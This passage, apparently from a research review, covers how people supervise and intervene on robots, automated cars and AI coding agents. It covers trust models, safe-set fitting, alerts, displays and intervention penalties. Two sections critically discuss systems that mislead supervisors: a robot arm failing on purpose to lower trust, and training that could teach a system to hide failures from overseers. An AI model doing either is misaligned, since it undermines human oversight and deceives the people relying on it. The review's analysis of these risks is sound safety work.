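The plan has some merit. Dropping a sealed bottle matters much less than breaking a glass, so a few harmless failures could prevent a serious one. Chen and colleagues also point out that their arm can't talk, which rules out a spoken warning. People also often learn more from seeing a machine fail than from reading that it might.

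But the failures would mislead the person about what the arm can do. The model represents trust as a single number, so in the model, failing with bottles lowers the person's expectations for every object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions. A person who judges each object separately would wrongly conclude that the arm is bad with bottles and would learn little about how it handles the glass. They might then take the bottles unnecessarily and still let the arm break the glass.

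Deliberate failure also undermines the model's assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and so judge it by its apparent ability. Someone who learned that the robot had failed on purpose would have to wonder whether any later failure was genuine, and whether the designers had hidden anything else. In a dangerous job, that doubt could do more damage than a broken glass.

The comparison with a trust-maximising plan is also a weak test. A better test would include a robot arm that stops in front of the glass and waits for help, or one that turns on a warning light. Either would show the person which object was the problem without using speech.

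### Combining interventions with other evidence

Interventions are more useful for estimating trust when a model can compare them with other information. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), described in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), makes this comparison for a person who supervises a robot and sometimes takes over. It estimates that person's trust from moment to moment, and the robot can use the estimate to change its behaviour when trust drops.

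OPTIMo models trust as a hidden quantity in a dynamic Bayesian network, which links its value at one moment to its value at the next and to what a researcher can observe. Zahedi and Sreedharan list four observations it uses: whether the robot is performing its task, whether the person intervenes, whether the person reports that trust has gone up or down, and a direct rating of trust. If somebody takes over but reports no loss of trust, OPTIMo can use that report as evidence that the intervention had another cause, whereas a plain count of interventions would record it as distrust.

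Direct ratings are useful only if people give them often enough. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, criticise the usual practice of giving people a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, because trust can grow and decay during the experiment. A single rating after the table-clearing task, for example, wouldn't show how much somebody trusted the arm when it reached for the glass.

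Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that trust completely determines how often the supervisor monitors the robot and when they step in. This is convenient for planning what a robot should do, but it means researchers can't use the model to test whether interventions reflect trust. Any level of trust they inferred from interventions would depend on that assumption.

Their own experiment shows why the assumption is risky. Participants supervised a robot over ten rounds, using a map that differed from the robot's more accurate one. The robot's most efficient route could look like a mistake to participants, who could stop the robot even though it would have reached its goal. In the last round, trust averaged 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people whose robot always took the efficient route, and 0.74 among people whose robot took the expected route until it had built up trust. A wrong map could cause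 both the low trust and the interventions, in which case the remedy is to correct the map.

*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) also objects that dynamic Bayesian networks lack a mathematical account of how trust stabilises when someone works with the same robot repeatedly. It proposes beta reputation, which in its simplest form sets the expected chance of success after s successes and f failures at (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2). One failure lowers this estimate from 83% to 71% after four successes, but only from 98% to 95% after 40. If trust stabilises this way, an experienced supervisor's intervention is less likely to reflect a sudden loss of trust and more likely to reflect something about the particular case.

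### Experienced users who interrupt more

Usage data from Claude Code fit that possibility. If interruptions mainly signalled distrust, people who let the agent act without approval should interrupt it less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more experienced users do both more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take all its actions without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

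Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. On this reading, a user can trust the agent more and also interrupt it more, because they now interrupt it instead of refusing permission beforehand.

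Many interruptions also have little to do with expecting a failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. These categories don't cover every interruption, and Claude itself assigned the reasons, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

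The rise from 5% to 9% could have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer, which gives them more time to interrupt. If the chance of interruption per minute stayed the same, turns about 1.8 times as long would produce the whole increase. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked.

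The figures are separate averages for users at each level of experience, so they don't show that the same people began both approving more and interrupting more. One group could be approving everything while another does most of the interrupting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

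Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's better performance could have reduced the need for help, raised trust, or done both.

The data don't show which interruptions were needed. Experienced users might interrupt more because they recognise real trouble sooner, or because they have become quicker to impose their own preferences. Anthropic mentions better instincts as a possible explanation, but the interruption rate can't confirm it. Researchers could restart a sample of interrupted sessions in a sealed copy of the project, without the user's correction, and check how often the agent finishes the job acceptably. They would also need to ask users, when they interrupt, how likely they think the agent is to succeed.

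## Changing the system so that it prompts fewer interventions

Supervisors often step in because the system does something that looks dangerous, or because it shows too little of what it has perceived. A designer can change both. In the Berkeley experiment, McPherson and colleagues estimated how close each supervisor would let a vehicle come to an obstacle, then made the vehicles turn away at that distance.

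### Fitting the supervisor's safe set

The method starts from interventions and works back to the beliefs that would explain them:

1. Show the supervisor scenes in which a vehicle heads for an obstacle, and record the vehicle's position and heading at each intervention.
2. Compute a library of value functions, each for a different assumed turn rate. The Berkeley library covered rates from 0 to 3, and the true rate was 1.
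3. For each value function, find the value at every recorded point, then take the mean and variance of these values.
4. Choose the value function that makes the recorded values most likely, assuming that they are normally distributed around their mean.
5. Treat that mean as the supervisor's margin μ, and make the vehicles turn away from any detected obstacle when their value under the chosen function falls to μ.

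In the fourth step, the likelihood of p recorded points at the best-fitting mean and variance σ² is (2πσ²)^(−p/2) × e^(−p/2). Only σ² differs between candidate turn rates, so the method picks the one that gives the recorded points the most similar values. This makes sense if the supervisor always steps in at the same perceived level of danger.

Take again the supervisor who believes that the turn rate is 0.75, wants no margin and so steps in at a distance of 3 when a vehicle heads straight for an obstacle of radius 1. When the vehicle's line passes half a unit to one side of the obstacle's centre, they wait until it is 2.18 units short of drawing level with the centre. Three candidate turn rates give these two points the following values:

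| Assumed turn rate | Value at the head-on intervention | Value at the off-centre intervention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.14 | 0.07 |

The method correctly chooses 0.75. Real interventions are noisy, so no candidate would fit this well.

The scenes need to vary, because noisy head-on approaches alone would bias the method towards low turn rates. Around a distance of 3, the same scatter in stopping distance produces a 15% smaller scatter in value at a turn rate of 0.75 than at 1, so the lower rate looks like the better fit. The boundary would still pass through the typical intervention point, so the error would matter mainly on approaches unlike the recorded ones.

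### Why turning at the boundary helps

Suppose the fit is exact and the supervisor's judgement has no noise. A vehicle that has detected an obstacle turns at the boundary of the supervisor's safe set and stays inside the set, which it can do because the model assumes that the supervisor never overrates the vehicle's agility. If the supervisor sees a vehicle outside the set, that vehicle can't have detected the obstacle, so removing the obstacle is not a false positive. McPherson and colleagues prove this for the idealised supervisor.

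The guarantee fails when there is noise, even if the fit is perfect. A vehicle that turns exactly at the boundary reaches a value of μ, where whether the supervisor steps in depends on the direction of a random error. If the supervisor looks once at that moment, the chance of a false positive is 50%. In the data used for fitting, about half of the interventions should fall at points the vehicle would still pass through before turning.

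The remedy is to make the vehicle turn earlier, at a value of μ plus two standard deviations of the supervisor's noise. On average, this keeps vehicles that have detected an obstacle away from more than 97% of the recorded intervention points, but it also lengthens their detours. If the supervisor in the example had a standard deviation of 0.25, the vehicle would turn at a distance of 3.77 instead of 3. In McPherson and colleagues' experiment, the vehicles turned at μ itself, not at this wider boundary.

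### The test with three teams

Each participant supervised three kinds of team. The standard team used the true safe set, the learned team used the set fitted to that participant, and the conservative team used the true turn rate but treated every obstacle as twice its real size. Participants compared all three possible pairs of teams, and the researchers balanced the order. The results cover 11 of the 12 participants.

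| Team | Mean false positives per trial | Predicted, relative to standard | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

The learned and conservative teams both led to significantly fewer false positives than the standard team (p = 0.0328 for learned, p < 0.01 for conservative). There were fewer false positives on average with the conservative team than with the learned team, but the difference wasn't significant.

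The predictions came from the 440 interventions that participants made before the main task. Of these, 397 were inside the standard safe set, where a vehicle that had detected the obstacle might still be driving towards it. Only 115 were inside the conservative set, which gives the prediction of 115 ÷ 397, or 29%. For the learned set, McPherson and colleagues used half of the 440, because the method puts the boundary at the mean of the recorded values. That prediction depends less on where people stepped in, so the conservative team is the better test of the model. The prediction for the conservative team implies about 3.6 false positives per trial, but participants made 4.68. The model correctly predicted the order and rough size of the reductions but overestimated how much the conservative set would reduce false positives.

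The other hoped-for benefits didn't clearly appear. Trust ratings were not significantly higher for the learned team than for the standard team (p = 0.21). The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement, but it gives no good reason to assume that reducing false positives raises trust. Participants also showed no preference between the learned and conservative teams (p = 0.8). McPherson and colleagues recorded completed trips and collisions but give no separate figures for them, so readers can't tell whether overall performance got better or worse as false positives fell.

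### What caution costs

Based on these results, a designer who only wants fewer false positives could skip the fitting and make every vehicle cautious. Fixed caution needs no calibration session, whereas the fitting used about 40 interventions from each participant. It also works for a supervisor who has just come on shift.

Caution may have done so well because turning earlier gives the supervisor more time. A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle of radius 1 turns 2.65 units from the obstacle's centre if it uses the standard set, 3 units away if its set is fitted to the supervisor in the example, and 4 units away if it treats the obstacle as having radius 2. If the vehicle fails to turn at that point, a supervisor who was waiting for the turn has 0.55, 0.67 or 1 unit of time left before a crash, respectively. Earlier turning therefore makes it safer to wait for evidence, whatever the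 supervisor believes about the turn rate. Some of the learned team's benefit may have come from this extra time rather than from matching supervisors' beliefs.

A personal fit can add efficiency. Doubling the radius of two obstacles of radius 1 closes any gap between them narrower than 2 units, even though a vehicle could drive straight through it. If the fit shows that a supervisor is mistaken only about turning, the gap stays open to a vehicle already heading through the middle, because that vehicle doesn't need to turn. In a crowded warehouse, this could let the robot take the short route instead of going round the building. The learned set produced shorter detours than the conservative one for 9 of the 11 participants.

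The experiment gave people little reason to value those shorter detours. McPherson and colleagues think participants cared more about how easily they could tell what the vehicles were going to do. Of the fitted sets, three resembled the standard set, three resembled the conservative one, and five produced gradual turns that began early. The three people whose own set resembled the conservative one were therefore comparing two similar sets.

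McPherson and colleagues suggest a follow-up with a more cautious baseline and a task that rewards efficiency. It would also help to give some participants a set fitted to somebody else. If those sets worked as well as participants' own, the designer could use one average boundary for everyone.

### Cars that learn from corrections

An overly cautious system can also prompt interventions, as when drivers press the accelerator because an assisted car is slower than they like. To reduce interventions based on preference like these, designers can adjust how the car drives using what the driver does after taking over, as well as where the driver takes over.

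In a 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust a car's planned speed wherever the driver had intervened. Drivers react late, so the algorithm extends each pedal correction backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds of driving. For example, a correction made between 100 and 160 metres along the road would start at 70 metres. Drivers also overreact, so the algorithm averages the corrected speed with the originally planned speed, then smooths the result. It directly copies changes made with the speed-setting lever.

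Forty-three people drove the same 4.5-kilometre rural road several times, first with the ordinary system and then with one that learned after each drive. The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5.

The fall in the share of driving time spent under corrections overstates how much effort drivers saved. A single push of the lever counted for as long as the changed speed remained in effect, and a change no longer counted once the learning system had adopted it. Pedal corrections, which take continuous effort, fell less sharply, from 22.32% to 12.04% of driving time. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because every driver used the ordinary system first to provide the corrections the learning system needed.

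Copying a driver's corrections makes sense only if the driver meant them and they were right. The simulated car also learned accidental inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose learning only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several drives. That would filter out accidental inputs but not consistent bad habits. In their earlier road study, most of the speed changes on straight roads took the car above the legal limit, so a car that copied them would prompt fewer interventions by speeding.

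Several drivers rated the new speeds higher but still preferred the ordinary system overall, mainly because the new one might drive faster or slower than the set speed on the display without showing why. Drivers asked for an icon or a short message.

### An alert that made people wait

When a vehicle has stopped, the supervisor has no movement to judge. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested what a display can do in that situation. Twenty-four people watched simulated automated vehicles driving around Coventry, England, in four 15-minute trials with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Their only job was to find vehicles that were stuck or no longer driving themselves and pass them to another operator.

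The screen showed the view from each vehicle, a timer for how long it had been stationary and a message giving the reason for the stop. The border of the video normally turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. In each trial, the researchers disabled this alert for one vehicle's final stop, which lasted much longer than ten seconds. Half of these final stops were meant to prompt an intervention, for example because the vehicle stayed put after the traffic light turned green, and the other half needed none.

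Without the alert, people intervened more often, both when they were supposed to (p = 0.004) and when they weren't (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the stuck vehicles.

This is less surprising given the design of the alert, which Bogg and Birrell call a "double-edged sword". Participants were told that an amber border meant the vehicle had stopped and estimated that the stop was probably temporary. But the border turned amber after ten seconds whether or not the stop was temporary, so participants saw the same reassuring signal for a stuck vehicle as for one waiting at a light.

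The experiment doesn't show that people would intervene more if they had never had the alert. By the final stop they had learned to expect the border to turn amber, so when it didn't, they may have thought the vehicle had a fault. The altered stop also always came last, when people might have been tired or impatient.

The longer a stop lasted, the more likely someone was to intervene, with a correlation of 0.828. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to the tension of watching something unfinished and a general preference for action. A simpler explanation is that a long wait was a sign of trouble, since stops meant to prompt an intervention averaged 51 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for stops in general.

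Better information about the stop seems more promising than a timed reassurance. Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs produced 53.7% of all unneeded interventions and lasted 45 seconds on average. Participants couldn't see whether the passengers were making progress, and one began to suspect a malfunction as time went on. Participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or updated messages. They already relied heavily on the messages, since they intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle asked for help and didn't intervene 94% of the time when it didn't ask.

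Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when all is well and no message when it is unsure. How well this works depends on how accurately the vehicle can detect that all is well. A vehicle that misclassified a breakdown as a passenger stop would send a reassuring message when the supervisor may need to intervene.

Coventry University reports that operators found clear, timely information useful but too many messages distracting. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the main paper on the same experiment, found that people supervising only three vehicles tended to micro-manage them and hand over control unnecessarily, while monitoring was best with five to seven. Supervisors with spare attention may need more to do as well as a better display.

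### Showing what the system has detected

In the Berkeley task, a display of detected obstacles would answer the supervisor's main question directly, without making the vehicles take longer routes. De Oliveira Faria, Merenda and colleagues tested a similar display in a driving simulator (*The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover*). It drew blue boxes around pedestrians and red boxes around other vehicles as an automated car approached intersections.

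Eight drivers each met 24 intersection events, half with boxes and half without. They took over 53 times, about 34 without boxes and 19 with them, so the takeover rate fell from 35% to 20%. Most of the takeovers were probably unneeded, because the researchers had positioned the pedestrians to avoid collisions and the car replayed routes driven by an expert. But de Oliveira Faria and colleagues report no significance test for the fall, and with only eight drivers, one or two nervous people could account for much of it.

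When drivers did take over with the boxes on, they acted sooner, braked harder and stopped further from the line (16.9 metres on average, compared with 11.5 without them). The boxes may have drawn attention to hazards as well as showing that the car had detected them. Earlier action might be useful in a real emergency, but here it may have made the remaining unneeded takeovers more disruptive.

The boxes also came from the simulator's complete record of the scene. On a real road, a missing box would be the important signal, since it could reveal a pedestrian the car hadn't detected. The experiment didn't test whether people can notice a missing box among many others. A box could also reassure the driver when the car has detected a pedestrian but is going to brake too late.

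### Showing how it behaves when it matters

Supervisors can also learn about a system before they start. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people only the situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference. For a self-driving car, these would include the car in front braking hard, but not driving on an empty motorway, where a slight change of speed hardly matters.

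The software finds these situations using the system's own estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things will turn out if it takes action a in state s. A state is critical if the best action's estimate exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. The software then groups similar critical states and shows one from each group, so that people don't watch several versions of the same scene.

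Huang and colleagues trained two driving systems for a simulated highway, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The systems had similar overall crash rates, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic that the other could handle. Sixty people learned about both systems from ten critical states, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states. They then looked at new traffic scenes and rated how likely they would be to take control.

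People who had seen the critical states were less inclined to take control overall, and more inclined to do so with the worse system than with the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups didn't distinguish significantly between the systems. This is better than a general fall in interventions, because people still treated the two systems differently. However, they rated still scenes and didn't have to decide while a car was moving.

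The demonstration didn't remove unneeded interventions. In a separate study, 72 people judged a computer-controlled paddle in the video game Pong. Almost half of those who had seen the paddle act correctly in critical states still chose to take control in similar states. People responded strongly when the examples showed a wrong action, but much less when the examples left out a critical state. This is a serious limit, because a system that doesn't detect a danger will leave it out of the examples it selects.

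### Practice

Experienced supervisors in the tunnel study stepped in later than novices, and their interventions helped the robot more. Practice may therefore be worthwhile, but Jiang and colleagues compared people who already differed in experience and didn't train anyone. The experienced users had worked with the simulator for one to five years, and they may also have known more about robotics in general.

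A short familiarisation is not enough to prevent unneeded interventions. Every Berkeley participant drove a vehicle for a minute before the interventions that McPherson and colleagues used for fitting, and most still intervened well before the vehicle had to turn. Driving it may also have misled them about how the controller turns, since a beginner on a keyboard probably turns later and less smoothly than the controller does.

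In simulator training, the instructor can let the system finish the scene after each intervention, then show whether it had detected the obstacle. Starting with low-risk cases, as the table-clearing robot did with its bottles, lets people see the system succeed before it handles riskier ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting the robot instead of training every operator to behave like an expert. The robot could estimate a supervisor's expertise from their behaviour, then give novices more guidance and interrupt experts less. They did not test such a robot, and one that mistook a cautious expert for a novice would add unwanted prompts.

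### When looking safe hides a failure

A system tuned to avoid worrying its supervisor may also remove the signs that it needs help. The Berkeley method partly guards against this, because a vehicle changes its path only for obstacles it has detected. If it misses one, it drives on and leaves the supervisor's safe set, and its failure to turn warns the supervisor more clearly than before. But if the vehicle detects an obstacle and misjudges its position, it might begin a smooth, early turn that reassures the supervisor and still ends in a crash.

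The danger is greater when a designer trains a system directly to reduce interventions. Schwager and colleagues describe an existing approach, Expert Intervention Learning, that treats stretches without an intervention as good behaviour and reinforces them. If the supervisor misses a failure, the training will reinforce the failure too. Over many rounds, the system could get better at failing in ways its supervisor doesn't notice.

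A researcher can check for this by staging failures with the old and new versions of the system and comparing how many the supervisor catches. Some of these failures should look calm, such as an early turn in the wrong direction. The researcher should also record how much time was left when the supervisor acted, because a display that delays people might not raise the miss rate until traffic gets faster.

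The two rates of intervention, for cases that need help and cases that don't, can then show whether supervisors have become better at telling the cases apart or just more reluctant to act. Signal detection theory combines them in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. Here are three invented results:

| Version | Interventions when needed | Interventions when not needed | d′ |
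|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| With a reassuring alert | 60% | 13% | 1.38 |
| With a display of detected objects | 80% | 13% | 1.97 |

The alert and the display reduce unneeded interventions equally, but only the display helps supervisors tell which cases need intervention. With the alert, supervisors miss twice as many failures as before.

Small studies can easily overlook a rise in missed failures. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 independent staged failures with each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but repeated cases from one person aren't independent, so the researcher also needs many supervisors.

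## Setting a penalty for intervening

A designer can also discourage unneeded interventions by penalizing supervisors for each one. In the Berkeley obstacle task, participants gained points when a vehicle completed a trip, lost points for a crash and lost half as many for removing an obstacle. This is a partial penalty, meaning that the penalty for each intervention is smaller than the penalty for the failure it is meant to prevent. McPherson and colleagues chose it to encourage people to save vehicles without "guessing wildly".

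Each removal also made a new obstacle appear elsewhere. Without that rule, participants could have reduced their total penalty by clearing the screen of obstacles before anything looked wrong. Suppose three more vehicles will approach an obstacle, and each has a 20% chance of failing to detect it. The obstacle will cause 0.6 crashes on average if nobody intervenes. The penalty for removing it is only half the penalty for a crash, so removing it immediately would be worthwhile. When a new obstacle replaces the old one, later vehicles face about as much danger as before, so a removal is worth the penalty only if it prevents a crash by the vehicle that is approaching now.

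### The break-even probability

Let a failure cost 1 unit and an intervention cost k units. A supervisor who thinks that the system will fail with probability p expects to lose p by leaving it alone. Intervening costs k whatever would have happened, provided that it always prevents the failure. The supervisor should therefore step in when

p > k.

The break-even probability, above which intervening has the better expected payoff, is k, or 50% in the Berkeley task. Since a vehicle has a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, a participant should leave it alone until its movement indicates that a crash is more likely than not.

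If there is no penalty for intervening, the slightest doubt justifies an intervention. If the penalty is below 0.2, even a supervisor who has no evidence about a vehicle does better to remove every obstacle it approaches. At the full penalty (k = 1), an intervention is penalized as much as a crash, so even a supervisor who is certain that the vehicle will crash has no reason to act.

Real interventions don't always work. If they prevent only a share q of the failures, the break-even probability rises from k to k/q. With k = 0.5, a participant whose removals come in time 80% of the time should remove only when the chance of a crash is at least 62.5%.

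Interventions also take effort, which acts as a charge that nobody set. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, include effort in a model of people who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the AI's and the person's chances of being right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort feels like a loss of 0.6 pence. The last term is then 0.1, so somebody who would be right 84% of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time.

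The same applies to a supervisor who has to drop other work to help a robot. If that feels a tenth as bad as a failure, and the score deducts half as much for intervening as for a failure, the supervisor will wait until the chance of failure reaches 60%. A designer who wants supervisors to weigh the true downsides of intervening should penalize only the part they don't already feel, such as the delay to other robots waiting for help.

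### Fewer false positives, more misses

Signal detection theory shows how a penalty affects both kinds of error. It represents the supervisor's evidence about each approaching vehicle as a number x. Higher values suggest that the vehicle has not detected the obstacle. x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 when the vehicle has detected the obstacle and d′, the supervisor's sensitivity, when it has not.

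Before seeing any evidence, the supervisor faces odds of 4 to 1 that the vehicle has detected the obstacle. A probability above k means odds of failure above k/(1 − k), so the evidence must favour "undetected" by more than

4k/(1 − k) to 1.

The general formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* multiplies the ratio of the base rates by a ratio of payoffs, and it gives the same result here. On the scale of x, the supervisor should step in above

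d′/2 + ln(4k/(1 − k)) ÷ d′.

With a sensitivity of 2 and a half charge, this threshold is 1 + 1.386/2, or 1.69. About 4.5% of detected obstacles produce evidence above 1.69, which is 3.6 of the 80 in every 100 encounters. About 38% of undetected obstacles produce evidence below it, which is 7.6 of the 20. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Charge k | Evidence required | Threshold on x | False positives per 100 encounters | Misses per 100 encounters |
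|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 to 1 | 1.14 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 1.69 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.75 | 12 to 1 | 2.24 | 1.0 | 11.9 |

Raising the penalty from a quarter to a half prevents 6.5 false positives and adds 3.7 misses. Raising it from a half to three quarters prevents only 2.6 more false positives and adds 4.3 more misses. A manager who looked only at false positives would think both increases had worked, even though the second added more errors than it prevented.

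The best penalty for an intervention matches the harm it does, because the supervisor then weighs interventions against crashes the same way the designer does. For example, if each intervention does a quarter as much harm as a crash, the total harm per 100 encounters is equivalent to 10.5 crashes with a penalty of 0.25, 11.6 with 0.5 and 14.2 with 0.75.

Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. With a half charge, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 3 makes 2.0 false positives and 3.0 misses, while one with a sensitivity of 1 makes 2.4 false positives and 16.2 misses. The second supervisor rarely intervenes needlessly, but only because the evidence is seldom strong enough to justify the charge for intervening. Penalising supervisors who can't see what the system is doing therefore mostly teaches them not to intervene.

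### When intervening scores zero

Two of the other experiments had no explicit charge. Intervening scored zero, so its cost was the points that the robot would have earned by succeeding. These payoffs convert to the same scale:

k = (score for success − score for intervening) ÷ (score for success − score for failure).

| Task | Success | Failure | Intervening | Equivalent charge k | Rely if the chance of success exceeds |
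|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-picking arm | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0.43 | 57% |
| Table clearing, wine glass | +3 | −9 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Table clearing, can | +2 | −4 | 0 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Table clearing, bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Relying on the shelf-picking arm earns an average of 3s − 4(1 − s) points, where s is the arm's probability of success. This is above zero when s is more than 4/7, or about 57%. The arm succeeded with 75% of difficult objects and 96% of easy ones, so relying on it earned an average of 1.25 points for difficult objects and 2.72 for easy ones. To maximize the score, somebody who knew these rates and had no other evidence should never have interrupted.

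The dual-task results showed that people who interrupted also lost their bonus for tracking the ball, so the true break-even point was slightly lower. The bonus was 0.25 points with the slow ball and 0.5 with the faster one. If people who relied on the robot earned the bonus as often as participants did overall, relying on it earned more points on average than interrupting when its chance of success was above 54% with the slow ball and 52% with the faster one.

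Live evidence can still justify an interruption. The arm fails in one difficult trial in four, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 3. If we ignore the bonus, interrupting is the better choice once the odds exceed 3 to 4, so the evidence must favour failure by more than 2.25 to 1. Seeing the gripper head for the obstacle could easily be enough. With an easy object, the evidence must favour failure by more than 18 to 1. Mangalindan and Srivastava gave participants a live view of the arm and two camera feeds from its gripper, so some of the interruptions may have been justified. Supervisors in the original version of the experiment had no evidence from the attempt itself, because they had to decide before it began.

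The scoring also affects when the robot should ask for help, which earned the team 1 point. If the supervisor never interrupts, the robot should attempt a difficult object, because trying earns an average of 1.25 points. Leaving the tracking bonus aside, that average falls below 1 if the supervisor interrupts more than 20% of such attempts, and the robot should then ask for help instead. The supervisor does the same joystick work either way, so the scheme penalizes stepping in unasked rather than the help itself.

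The scoring that Chen and colleagues used for table clearing in effect sets a full penalty for intervening on the bottle. Someone who picks up the bottle scores zero, the same as someone who lets the arm drop it, so intervening can never score more than leaving the arm alone.

### Whether people respond to the payoffs

The Berkeley experiment can't show whether its penalty worked, because every participant faced the same one. The reductions in false positives came from changing how the vehicles drove. A direct test would have people supervise the same vehicles under penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and count both false positives and misses.

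The closest controlled evidence comes from perception experiments. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more. In some trials, a correct answer on one side earned three times as many points as a correct answer on the other. In others, both earned the same, but participants were told that one side was three times as likely to be correct.

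Someone trying to earn the most points should move their threshold equally far in both cases. People moved it in the right direction, but not far enough:

| What was three to one | Median shift in threshold | Best shift | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 28% to 41% |
| Stated likelihood | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.95 | 70% to 79% |

The ranges cover cues that appeared before and after the dots and that favoured either side. The likelihood cues were right in 66% of trials instead of the stated 75%, so people responded to them slightly too strongly given the true odds. Even so, people responded much less to rewards than to probabilities.

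If supervisors behave the same way, a penalty will have a weaker effect than the break-even rule predicts. Charges of 0.25 and 0.75 correspond to payoff ratios of 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so the dot experiment is a fair guide for charges of this size. Suppose a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 adjusts fully to the 20% failure rate but makes only a third of the full adjustment for the charge.

| Charge k | False positives, full adjustment | False positives, one-third adjustment | Misses, full adjustment | Misses, one-third adjustment |
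|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 9.0 |

Tripling the penalty now cuts unneeded interventions by about half instead of nine tenths. A designer could set a higher one to compensate, but any supervisor who gave the penalty its full stated weight would then allow far too many failures.

Judging dots differs from supervising in ways that could matter. Participants in the dot task could only win points, never lose them, and received no feedback after each decision. The Berkeley participants watched their score change, so they could learn how their interventions affected it.

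People may also dislike doing the same thing over and over. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* considers this as a possible explanation for why people set poor thresholds in a memory test where the best strategy was to give nearly the same answer every time. Under a heavy penalty for intervening, a supervisor is similarly expected to watch and do nothing for long periods.

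Money had a much larger effect in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, which paid people to intervene instead of charging them for it. They gave 180 people up to 30 distorted images to classify in five minutes. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had classified the image themselves and the AI had low confidence in its answer.

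| Payment | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The flat bonus doubled the reward for a correct answer when people solved the image alone. Ignoring the time it took, solving an image alone therefore had a higher expected reward whenever a person's chance of being right was more than half the AI's. So people relied on the AI much less, even on images where it was better than they were. On those images, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the flat bonus and to 52.3% with the targeted one.

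The fall in reliance is convincing, but the differences in accuracy are not. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy by a standardised difference of only 0.09, with a t statistic of 5.04. With two groups of 60 people, a difference that small should give a t of about 0.5. Their weighting method seems to have made the evidence look much stronger than it is, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

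Drivers seem to make reasonable choices when they have time to think. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of decisions in an automated car from −10 to 10. For a possible collision at an intersection, the average ratings were:

| | Another car is coming | No car is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
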